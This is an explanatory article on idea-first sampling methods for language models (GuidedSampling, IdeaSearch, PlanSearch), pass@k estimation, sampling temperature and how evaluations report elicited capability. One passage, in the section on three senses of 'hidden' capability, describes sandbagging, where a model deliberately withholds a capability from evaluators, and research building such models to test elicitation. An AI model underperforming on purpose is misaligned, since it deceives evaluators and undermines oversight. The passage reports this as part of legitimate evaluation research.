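# Asking a model for ideas before solutions: what it reveals about capability and how evaluations should report it

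## Sampling, scores and the meaning of hidden capability

Idea-first sampling is a family of methods in which a large language model first writes short statements of how to attack a problem, then writes full solutions that each follow one of them. Researchers call these statements ideas, concepts, plans, observations, hints or sketches. A model that fails a problem on many direct attempts sometimes solves it this way, so the choice of method affects how capable the model looks on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

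Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedSampling*, sampled 1,000 direct solutions to a problem from MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems. The task was to find the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6) over all real x and y. The AM-GM inequality (the arithmetic mean of non-negative numbers is never less than their geometric mean) was used in 892 of the solutions, and those attempts repeatedly reached a wrong answer. When the model named candidate theorems first and then wrote solutions from each, only 77 of 1,000 solutions used AM-GM. The rest used other theorems, such as the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Where they give the example, Handa and colleagues don't name the model or its sampling settings, or report how many of the second thousand solutions were correct. Their main study used two small models of about three billion parameters each.

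They blame the failures on overuse of one theorem, AM-GM, but it is enough to solve the problem. Applying AM-GM to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1 gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|, and likewise y⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|y|. Adding the two shows that the denominator is at least 4(|x| + |y|), and hence at least 4(x − y). The fraction therefore has a maximum of 1/4, at x = 1, y = −1. So the model was repeating a workable approach and carrying it out badly, which is a different fault from never thinking of the right theorem. Other theorems might still help if the model handles them better.

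Repeating the same concept across solutions is common, at least in small models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the two models in the main study, wrote 100 solutions to each of the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval. Handa and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to name the single concept each solution depended on. By this count, Llama used an average of 2.75 distinct concepts per problem, and just one on 36.4% of the problems.

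### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, the sampler, picks one. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats. Because the pick is random, the same prompt can lead to different solutions.

Decoding settings control how random the pick is. As *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) explains, a low temperature piles probability onto the likeliest tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it toward unlikely ones. In symbols, a temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Top-p is a cut-off. The sampler ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest group of likeliest ones whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards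 the rest. Suppose that a model is about to name a theorem and has three candidate tokens:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2, no cut-off | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

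With the settings in the last row, the sampler always picks token A. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direct-sampling baseline in *GuidedSampling* used exactly these settings. If these settings also produced the 1,000 solutions to the inequality problem, part of the sameness came from the sampler, not the model.

Raising the temperature does not always help. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* tested Qwen3.5 agents at temperature 2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The agents resolved none with top-p, but 46–62% with top-nσ, a newer rule that sets its cutoff according to the shape of the token probabilities. More randomness among tokens also adds few new ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 990 ideas at each temperature. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 raised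 the number of idea categories from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 much of the text was too garbled to sort. Evaluators cannot adjust the temperature of some recent models. The same study notes that the reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol exposes no temperature setting.

Repeated sampling, or drawing many independent solutions to one problem from the same prompt, is the simplest way to use more computation on a problem, and it can work very well. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software faults. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The attempts varied only because the model sampled at a positive temperature, and Brown and colleagues suggested adding higher-level sources of variety. Labiad and colleagues criticize this approach more sharply, arguing that token-level noise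 tends to produce near duplicates instead of different ideas.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers in this area often report pass@1, the chance that a single sampled solution is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Small differences in p matter a great deal. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three HumanEval problems that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With 100 attempts, the formula gives near certainty of solving the first two problems and about a 39% chance of solving the hardest. An evaluator who looked at only one attempt at the hardest problem would almost always record that Codex could not solve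 it.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a larger pool of samples. Chen and colleagues drew n solutions per problem, counted the c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Take n = 10 samples, c = 2 correct, and k = 5. There are C(8, 5) = 56 groups of five made up entirely of failures, out of C(10, 5) = 252 groups in all. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.2. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

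Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672 for the same data, produces a biased estimate. The estimate is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. A larger n reduces the bias, and they used 200 samples for values of k up to 100.

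The best sampling temperature depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that temperature 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, with top-p at 0.95 throughout. A low temperature suits a single attempt because it favors the outputs the model rates as most probable. Raising it makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of a hundred has to succeed. An evaluator who draws more samples but keeps the temperature tuned for pass@1 will therefore understate pass@100.

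Even the ranking of two models can change with k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite with the version trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-following version did much better at pass@1, but the base version overtook it as k increased. Wang and colleagues saw the same crossing in many, though not all, of the models and benchmarks they tried. They suspect that training a chatbot to give one correct answer narrows the range of answers it produces.

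### Who recognises the right answer

Pass@k gives credit if any of the k sampled solutions is correct, but a correct solution is useful only if something can identify it. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of the k samples. A verifier, the usual term for whatever decides whether a solution is correct, may be a set of hidden tests, a known answer or a judging model.

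Sampling can produce a correct solution much more often than selection methods can find it. On MATH, Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, and the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they picked one answer per problem without looking at the answer key, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the solutions, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

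Verifiers are also sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they could check came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

A model can also reach the right numerical answer by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. That is reassuring for this model on these problems, but less so for Pythia-160M, a tiny model that went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Nobody checked its reasoning in the same way, and with 10,000 tries at a short answer, guessing could account for much of the rise.

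### Elicitation and three senses of "hidden"

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show what it can do, using prompts, tools, sampling or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists typical techniques: prompts that encourage strategic thinking, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. The institute cites research that found the gains equivalent to those from five to twenty times more training compute. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that tuning prompts too closely to the test items makes a model look better than it is.

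The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a plain set-up and its score under a stronger one. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, going from one attempt to 250 gave a gap of about 40 percentage points, with unit tests as the verifier. The model ran inside a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), which is the software that prompts a model, gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. This harness let the model navigate and edit a code repository, and each attempt was a whole series of exchanges between the model and the harness.

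When a stronger set-up raises a score, people often say that it revealed a hidden capability. The phrase covers three quite different situations.

A correct solution may be rare under the default prompt, as with Codex's one-in-two-hundred problem, where drawing more samples is enough to uncover it. A long run of failures is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because a model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt will fail 1,000 times in a row about one time in twenty.

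Alternatively, the model may keep returning to one approach, so that in practice it never reaches a solution it could carry out if it started elsewhere. Drawing more samples from the same prompt then mostly repeats the same failure. There is no sharp line between a solution the model never reaches and one it rarely reaches. If the sampler has no cut-off, every possible text has some chance of appearing, so "never" just means "not within any practical number of samples". With a strict top-p, though, some solutions have a probability of exactly zero, and the evaluator can reach them only by changing the settings or by changing the prompt, as idea-first sampling does.

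Finally, a model may withhold a capability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* describes models built with deliberately hidden capabilities to test which methods could recover them. In such cases the model could produce the answer, but something in its training leads it not to. A model that underperforms on direct questions may also leave out its best ideas when an evaluator asks for them.

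If a model scores higher after listing ideas, the ideas may have moved it off a bad approach, or the evaluator may have drawn too few direct samples or used settings that allowed too little variation. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations only by comparing the result with well-run repeated sampling.

### Earlier prompting methods

Idea-first sampling grew out of attempts to make models reason in words before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, got models to write out intermediate steps. In Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, the model proposes several next steps, the model or a separate verifier rates them, and a search procedure follows the promising ones and backs out of the others. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, treats chain-of-thought as a component of such search methods. Step-back prompting, published in 2024, has the model state the general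 principle behind a problem before working on the details. Wang and colleagues objected that the early search methods had mostly been shown to work on contrived puzzles, such as combining four numbers to make 24, where the steps to search over are obvious.

All of these methods make the model write more text, and evaluators could use those extra tokens for more direct attempts instead. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several prompting methods with repeated sampling on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method beat repeated sampling in any of the four settings when both used the same number of tokens. Methods in which the model criticised or rewrote its own work did worse than repeated sampling in all twelve comparisons, while those without self-criticism roughly matched it.

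## Theory: when ideas should raise the chance of a correct solution

Whether idea-first sampling beats repeated sampling on a problem depends on how often the model succeeds with each idea and how many solutions it samples for each. Handa and colleagues proved a theorem about this when they introduced GuidedSampling, and Labiad and colleagues later gave a more precise analysis.

### The GuidedSampling theorem

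Let p be the chance that one direct solution is correct. In GuidedSampling, the model first picks an idea c, with probability P(c), and then writes a solution that follows it, which is correct with probability p(c). The chance that a GuidedSampling solution is correct is therefore the average of p(c) over all ideas, weighted by P(c).

Handa and colleagues call an idea relevant if it points toward a correct line of reasoning. They assume that every relevant idea multiplies the chance of success by some factor greater than 1, and they write k_min for the smallest of these factors (this k has nothing to do with the k in pass@k). Relevant ideas then contribute at least k_min × P(relevant) × p to the average. Irrelevant ideas cannot contribute less than zero, so idea-first sampling is sure to do better if

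P(relevant) > 1/k_min.

If every relevant idea at least doubles the chance of success, more than half of the model's ideas must be relevant. If every relevant idea multiplies it by ten, just over a tenth is enough.

Handa and colleagues state their full condition, which also counts successes from irrelevant ideas, as "if and only if", but their proof supports only the "if". Suppose a model has two relevant ideas, picks each of them 10% of the time, and never succeeds with any other idea. One multiplies the baseline chance of success, p, by 1.1 and the other by 20. Then k_min is 1.1, and the condition requires 91% of ideas to be relevant, when only 20% are. Yet the average chance of success is 0.1 × 1.1p + 0.1 × 20p = 2.11p, more than twice the baseline.

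The assumption already contains most of the conclusion. All that remains to be proved is that an average goes up when enough of its parts go up by enough. Handa and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that a relevant idea carries positive information about the correct solution. But they measure information as log p(c) − log p, which is positive exactly when p(c) is greater than p, so the justification restates the assumption.

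An idea's relevance to a problem also doesn't determine whether it helps. The AM-GM inequality was relevant to the maximum problem in the ordinary sense, yet the solutions that used it kept failing. A model can also propose an irrelevant idea and still solve the problem. In one HumanEval exercise, the task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct proposed a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, which is unsuited to this task. It then wrote a correct program that stored the numbers it had seen and compared each new one with them. Handa and colleagues count this as recovery from an irrelevant idea and say that such cases are rare.

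They also say that relevant ideas were common, or helped a lot, in most of the cases they studied, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on programming problems. To check this directly, an evaluator would have to decide which ideas are relevant before seeing results, then draw enough solutions from each one to estimate its p(c).

The theorem is also limited to comparing the chances that a single solution is correct. A higher chance per solution would also mean a higher pass@k on that problem if the model picked a new idea for every solution. But GuidedSampling generates a short list of ideas and uses each one many times, so its pass@k has to be calculated differently.

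### Yield and dilution

Labiad and colleagues start from a fixed list of M ideas and a budget of k solutions, with k/M solutions for each idea. They assume that attempts succeed or fail independently once the list is fixed, and that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same solution. The method fails only if every attempt with every idea fails, so its chance of failure is the product of each attempt's chance of failure.

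Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Labiad and colleagues define the yield of an idea as

λ = −log(1 − p),

where p is the chance that one solution following the idea is correct and the logarithm is natural. For small p the yield is almost the same as p: a success rate of 0.01 gives a yield of 0.01005. At higher rates it grows faster, to 0.223 for a success rate of 0.2 and 2.303 for 0.9. If λ₀ is the yield of direct sampling and λ̄ is the average yield of the ideas on the list, then

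pass@k with direct sampling = 1 − e^(−kλ₀)

pass@k with ideas = 1 − e^(−kλ̄).

Ideas help exactly when λ̄ is greater than λ₀. This is a true "if and only if", and k drops out of the comparison.

A list of ideas with uneven success rates can beat direct sampling even when its average success rate is lower. Two ideas with success rates of 0.9 and 0.05 average 0.475, slightly below direct sampling at 0.5. But one attempt with each idea solves the problem 90.5% of the time, against 75% for two direct attempts, because the good idea is guaranteed an attempt.

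Each idea also takes up part of the budget, so adding one to the list raises pass@k only if its yield is above the average of the ideas already there. An idea below that average lowers pass@k by taking attempts away from better ones, which Labiad and colleagues call dilution. This can happen even with an idea that beats direct sampling. For example, if direct sampling has a yield of 0.01 and the list averages 0.05, adding an idea with a yield of 0.02 lowers pass@k.

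### A worked example

If a model solves a problem directly with probability 0.01 per attempt, 100 direct solutions give it a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, chance of at least one success. Suppose it instead lists ten ideas and writes ten solutions for each. If nine of the ideas are poor, with a success rate of 0.002 per solution, the chance of at least one success depends on the success rate of the tenth.

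| How the 100 solutions are spent | Average yield | Chance of at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, p = 0.01 | 0.0101 | 63.4% |
| Nine poor ideas and one with p = 0.20 | 0.0241 | 91.0% |
| Nine poor ideas and one with p = 0.05 | 0.0069 | 50.0% |
| Four poor ideas and one with p = 0.05 | 0.0119 | 69.5% |
| Only the idea with p = 0.05 | 0.0513 | 99.4% |

In the third row, the model finds an idea with five times the success rate of direct sampling, but the method still does worse than direct sampling because 90 of the 100 solutions follow ideas that almost never work. Removing five of the nine poor ideas is enough to make the method better than direct sampling. If all nine stay on the list, the tenth idea needs a success rate of about 0.079 for the method to break even. A method can therefore do worse overall even when it produces the idea that solves the problem.

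### Why easy problems leave little to gain

If each sample succeeds with probability p, direct sampling with a budget of k samples fails with probability (1 − p)^k, and no method can improve on it by more than that. Labiad and colleagues give the example of a problem with a success rate of 0.1 and a budget of 128, where direct sampling fails about 1.4 times in a million. They add that steering a model into a narrower region helps little if the model already covers the useful approaches well. For these reasons, they test on problems where direct sampling does badly.

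Whether a problem counts as easy depends on the number of attempts. With five attempts instead of 128, direct sampling fails on the same problem 59% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for ideas to raise the chance of a correct solution.

Very hard problems also show little measured gain unless the ideas are exceptionally good. Suppose a list of ideas doubles the yield. If direct sampling solves a problem 99% of the time within the budget, the success rate rises to 99.99%. If direct sampling solves it 1% of the time, the rate rises to 1.99%. The gain is largest in the middle, where 50% becomes 75%. The same improvement in ideas can therefore look large or negligible depending on which problems are in the benchmark and how many solutions the evaluator allows.

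### How pass@1 can fall while pass@10 rises

Benchmark scores average over problems, and the average can favor one method at pass@1 and the other at pass@10. For example, a benchmark might have two problems, A and B. Direct sampling solves A with probability 0.8 per attempt and never solves B. Idea-first sampling solves A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1. This example assumes that attempts are independent.

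| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, pass@1 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Idea-first sampling, pass@1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Direct sampling, pass@10 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Idea-first sampling, pass@10 | 99% | 65% | 82% |

Direct sampling stays ahead on A at every k, but its lead shrinks from 40 percentage points at the first attempt to less than one by the tenth. On B, idea-first sampling's lead grows from 10 points to 65 over the same attempts. Idea-first sampling has the higher average from the third attempt on. Wang, Cassano and colleagues observed a similar fall in pass@1 with PlanSearch, their idea-first method for programming problems.

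*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments on models, explains why the crossing requires an average over more than one problem. If each method's attempts at a single problem are independent draws from one distribution, a higher success rate per attempt always gives a higher pass@k, so the method that is better at k = 1 is better at every k. This does not apply to the pair of ideas with success rates of 0.9 and 0.05, because an even split over a fixed list is not a set of draws from one distribution. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) makes the related observation that at large k, the problems with the lowest success rates dominate the average, since the others are nearly always solved.

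Jeong studies temperature, but the same algebra applies to any change that lowers success rates on easy problems and raises them on hard ones. He proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if raising the temperature has a better proportional effect on problems with lower success rates and the score has a single peak as temperature varies. He also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls as k grows. A larger budget therefore favors whichever method does better on the problems that still fail, which is not necessarily the more varied method.

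### What writing the ideas down can add

If a model's written ideas match the approaches it would have taken anyway, writing them down doesn't raise its success rate. This is an inference from the formulas above, not a result that either group reports. Every direct solution takes some approach, even if the model never names it, so the direct success rate p is already an average over approaches, weighted by how often the model takes each one. That average stays the same if the model names ideas in the same proportions and carries out a named idea only as well as an unnamed one.

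Suppose a model takes approach A 90% of the time and never succeeds with it. It takes approach B the other 10% of the time and succeeds with it with probability 0.1. Its direct success rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, as in the earlier example. The table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 solutions.

| How the model chooses its approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 63.4% |
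| A newly drawn idea for every solution, in the usual proportions | 63.4% |
| Ten ideas drawn independently in the usual proportions, ten solutions each | 49.0% |
| Exactly nine copies of A and one of B, ten solutions each | 65.1% |
| A and B once each, fifty solutions each | 99.5% |

The model's success rate with each approach is the same in every row. Reusing ten independently drawn ideas is worse than direct sampling, because 35% of the time none of the ten is B and all 100 solutions are wasted. Assigning exactly a tenth of the solutions to B removes that risk and brings a small gain. Raising B's share to half brings a much larger one.

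An instruction to list different ideas, without repeats, does change the proportions. This helps only if the neglected approaches are better than the usual one. If B never works and A succeeds 1 time in 90, direct sampling still has a success rate of 0.01, but the fifty-fifty split lowers the chance of success from 63.4% to 42.8%. A detailed idea might also supply part of the solution and raise the success rate of an approach the model already uses, which would be a real change but not a gain in variety.

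*QuasiMoTTo* (2026) offers evidence that spreading samples evenly can help by itself. The method replaces the independent random numbers used in ordinary sampling with numbers that are spaced apart. Each number is still equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, but together they cover the range more evenly. Pass@k was higher with stratified sampling, which draws one number from each equal slice of the range, than with independent sampling, and it was higher still with a regular lattice of numbers.

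An ablation by Labiad and colleagues fits the same account. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct spread 128 solutions over ten ideas instead of one, pass@128 rose from 22.7% to 39.8%, while pass@1 hardly changed. The ideas were no better on average, but the result no longer depended on a single sampled idea.

A score that levels off with more direct samples is weaker evidence that a model is stuck on one approach, because returns diminish even when attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.01 per attempt, the first 100 attempts give a 63.4% chance of at least one success, and the next 100 add only 23 points. *PlanDiv* (2026) found a curve that levels off for models that control robots. On CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, increasing the number of candidate action sequences from one to four added 0.15–0.21 completed tasks, and increasing it from four to eight added only 0.06–0.07.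 The paper attributes this to drawing every candidate from one distribution, but independent attempts would also show diminishing returns.

### Dividing the budget among ideas

Labiad and colleagues split the budget evenly, which they note is not the best split. Because yields add up, an evaluator who knew every idea's success rate would give the whole budget to the best idea. In the worked example, that would raise the losing 50.0% to 99.4%.

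Nobody knows this in advance, so the practical choice is how many ideas to use. With a fixed budget, more ideas improve the odds that the list includes a good one but leave fewer solutions for each. In most of Handa and colleagues' tests, which had a budget of 100 calls, pass@50 rose at first as the number of ideas grew, then sometimes fell. The best number varied with the task, and they call for adaptive strategies. Labiad and colleagues leave the search for a better split of the budget to future work, but describe it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which slot machine pays best while playing them.

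Adaptive allocation has a limit that neither paper mentions. When the goal is one correct solution to one problem and the verifier reports only pass or fail, adapting cannot raise the chance of success within k attempts above that of the best fixed schedule. Every report before the first success is a failure, so up to that point a rule for choosing the next idea produces a sequence that the evaluator could have written out beforehand. Adapting can still save attempts after a success. If nothing distinguishes the ideas at the start, the best fixed schedule splits attempts evenly among them, since each failure makes an idea look worse than one with fewer failures.

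To do better, an evaluator needs richer feedback, such as how many tests a program passed or a score for a partial solution. *Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies scores that a separate model gives to partial solutions, and uses the same product formula for the chance of success. If the scores are fully reliable, all attempts should go to the top-scoring candidate. At the other extreme, each candidate in their model either always works or never does, so one attempt per candidate is enough and the attempts should be spread across candidates. Between these extremes, the best split roughly follows the scores.

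They also identify a problem that applies to lists of ideas. If seven of ten ideas are rewordings of proof by induction, splitting attempts evenly among the ten gives induction 70% of the attempts. Their method, DORA, gives less weight to candidates that resemble one another. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, DORA reached 68.7% accuracy with 64 attempts per problem, while the best of three other search methods reached 67.4% with 256. Labiad and colleagues told their model not to repeat ideas but did not remove any duplicates it wrote.

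An evaluation can also split its attempts between direct and idea-first sampling. In the example with problems A and B, three direct attempts solve 49.6% of problems on average and three idea-first attempts solve 52.8%, but one direct and two idea-first attempts solve 55.9%. With ten attempts, idea-first sampling alone is best. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) uses this kind of mixture in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own graded solutions. It treats five strategies and the plain prompt as six options, tries each a few times on every problem, and assigns the remaining attempts according to the results. However, it aims to collect useful training examples, so it can keep learning from an option after a success.

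Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, learned the best mix of models, temperatures and other settings. On code generation, the mix was more accurate than the best single configuration and used 1/128 of the compute. Part of an apparent gain from ideas could therefore come from mixing configurations of any kind.

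## Controlled experiments on programming problems

Programming problems are well suited to testing idea-first sampling because hidden tests can check every program, so nobody has to pick out the correct one. Wang and colleagues ran the original experiment in the 2024 paper that introduced PlanSearch. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, on one benchmark, o1-mini. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results describe models from 2024.

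### Is the idea what a failing model lacks?

Wang and colleagues began with two smaller tests of GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with known release dates.

In the first experiment, they gave GPT-4o-mini good ideas to see what it would do with them. They had GPT-4o attempt each problem 1,000 times and dropped the problems it never solved. A language model then read each remaining problem with a correct program and described the program in words, at a length set by the prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote a program from this description, or sketch.

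GPT-4o-mini solved more problems when given a sketch of a solution, and longer sketches helped more. Even sketches of about ten tokens made a clear difference. Ten tokens are enough for something like "sort the intervals, then sweep left to right", which names an approach but leaves all the code to the model. A sketch of several hundred tokens can spell out a program almost line by line, so the gains from short sketches are better evidence that the model lacked an idea. But the ideas came from working programs written by a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini could carry them out, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have thought of them.

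In the second test, GPT-4o-mini wrote its own sketches, five for each problem, and then 25 programs for each sketch. Wang and colleagues left out problems that it always or never solved, because its success on those did not vary with the sketch. That left 75 problems, 375 sketches and 9,375 programs. If the sketch determines whether a program passes, nearly all the programs from one sketch should pass or nearly all should fail. When Wang and colleagues grouped the programs by sketch instead of by problem, the solve rates moved toward 0% and 100%. They concluded that most of the variation in success comes from whether the sketch is correct.

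Some of that movement was inevitable, because a problem's solve rate is an average over its sketches, and an average is never more extreme than the most extreme numbers in it. Small samples also push measured rates toward 0% or 100%. A sketch whose programs pass 5% of the time will still produce 25 failures in a row 28% of the time. Nobody judged the sketches separately, so a "correct" sketch is little more than one followed by programs that passed. The model was also instructed to follow its sketch, so a bad sketch could have made it fail a problem that it would have solved directly.

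Still, if a given sketch does tend to produce correct programs either nearly always or almost never, a second program from the same sketch usually adds little. It is better to use the attempt on a new sketch, and Wang and colleagues built both of their methods on that principle.

### IdeaSearch and PlanSearch

IdeaSearch is the simpler method. The model describes a solution in words, and a separate copy of the model writes the program. The copy sees only the problem and the description. The prompt for ideas warns the model that its intuition may mislead it and asks for ideas it would not usually have. Apart from that request, IdeaSearch relies on random sampling to vary the ideas.

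PlanSearch builds the variety into the procedure:

1. The model reads the problem and writes some observations, typically three to six. These are short hints, such as "use binary search".
2. The software forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty subset. From n observations this gives 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 subsets, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.
3. For each subset, the model reads the problem again with those observations and derives new ones from them. The software forms subsets of the new observations in the same way.
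4. For each combination at the end of this process, the model writes a solution in words, quoting the observations it relies on.
5. A further prompt supposes that this solution is wrong and asks for criticism, which leads to a second solution.
6. The model turns each solution into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

The number of programs grows quickly. If the model wrote four observations every time, two layers would give 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. With two solutions for each, that would make 242 programs. Five observations every time would give 512 programs. In practice, a run usually produced 300 to 400 programs.

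Wang and colleagues expected many of the observations to be wrong, although the later prompts tell the model they are correct. The observations are meant to give the model many different starting points. This might work better than IdeaSearch, because an unusual observation in the prompt changes how often the model takes each approach.

### The baseline and its settings

A gain from asking for ideas first means little if the direct sampling it is compared with used poor settings. Wang and colleagues tried every temperature from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, for both repeated sampling and IdeaSearch. Higher temperatures improved pass@k for both methods, though the gains appeared to level off near the top of the range. They chose a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95, which lets direct samples vary far more than the top-p of 0.5 that Labiad and colleagues found in the GuidedSampling baseline.

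Two features of the comparison still favor the idea-first methods. Wang and colleagues plot the temperature sweep only for k below 100, but their main results use k = 200, and the best temperature for direct sampling may be higher with more attempts. The repeated-sampling prompt also contained worked examples and told the model to return only the program, so the model could not reason in words first. IdeaSearch allowed it to, so part of the method's advantage could come from reasoning of any kind rather than from generating ideas.

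To check this, Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons and writes the program in one response. IdeaSearch did somewhat better. They suspect this is because it splits the work into two responses, but they did not test that separately.

The PlanSearch paper compared methods using the same number of generated programs for each, even though PlanSearch used about six times as many tokens per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The LiveCodeBench problems were released between May and September 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended in April, so the model could not have seen the solutions.

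### Results by model

The scores on LiveCodeBench, in percent, were:

| Model | Direct, pass@1 | Direct, pass@200 | IdeaSearch, pass@200 | PlanSearch, pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

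For the first four models, PlanSearch solved 11.6 to 21.4 percentage points more of the problems than 200 direct attempts did. IdeaSearch accounted for at least half of that gain for each model, and almost four fifths for GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore came from writing down one idea before each program, and PlanSearch's tree of observations added the rest.

The paper's abstract compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77.0% with 41.4%, which is DeepSeek-Coder-V2's pass@1, and 60.6%, which is GPT-4o's score with 200 direct attempts. These were the best results any of the four models achieved without ideas, so they are a reasonable benchmark for a leaderboard. To see what ideas did for Claude, the right comparison is with its own 55.6%, which gives a gain of 21.4 points rather than the 16.4 implied by the abstract's comparison with 60.6%.

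The ranking of the models also depends on the method, and each of the three methods puts a different model first on the same problems. With one direct attempt, the four models are within 2.4 points of one another, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is first by a tenth of a point. With 200 direct attempts, GPT-4o leads by five points. With PlanSearch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by four points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had been level with GPT-4o-mini, passes it by more than five.

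Wang and colleagues also ran the four models on two easier benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Both are sets of short Python exercises with more tests than the original versions, so wrong programs are less likely to pass. PlanSearch again had the highest pass@200 for every model, beating direct sampling by 1.3 to 9.6 points on HumanEval+ and by 4.8 to 10.7 points on MBPP+. IdeaSearch also beat direct sampling in every case except GPT-4o on HumanEval+, where it scored 97.6% and direct sampling scored 98.2%.

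Wang and colleagues computed these scores with Chen and colleagues' formula for pass@k, which assumes that the samples are independent. Programs from one PlanSearch run share observations, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The formula then gives the chance that a random group of k programs from that particular run contains a success. Another run, with different observations, could do better or worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but don't think it matters much at k = 200.

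### A reasoning model gained almost nothing

The o1-mini result bears most directly on current models. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and PlanSearch raised its pass@200 only from 90.8% to 91.3%. Wang and colleagues say each benchmark has problems numbering in the low hundreds, so the difference is about one problem. At low k, PlanSearch did worse than direct sampling.

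They offer two explanations. The model already searches through possibilities in its own reasoning, so a second layer of search may add little. And a score above 90% leaves little room to improve.

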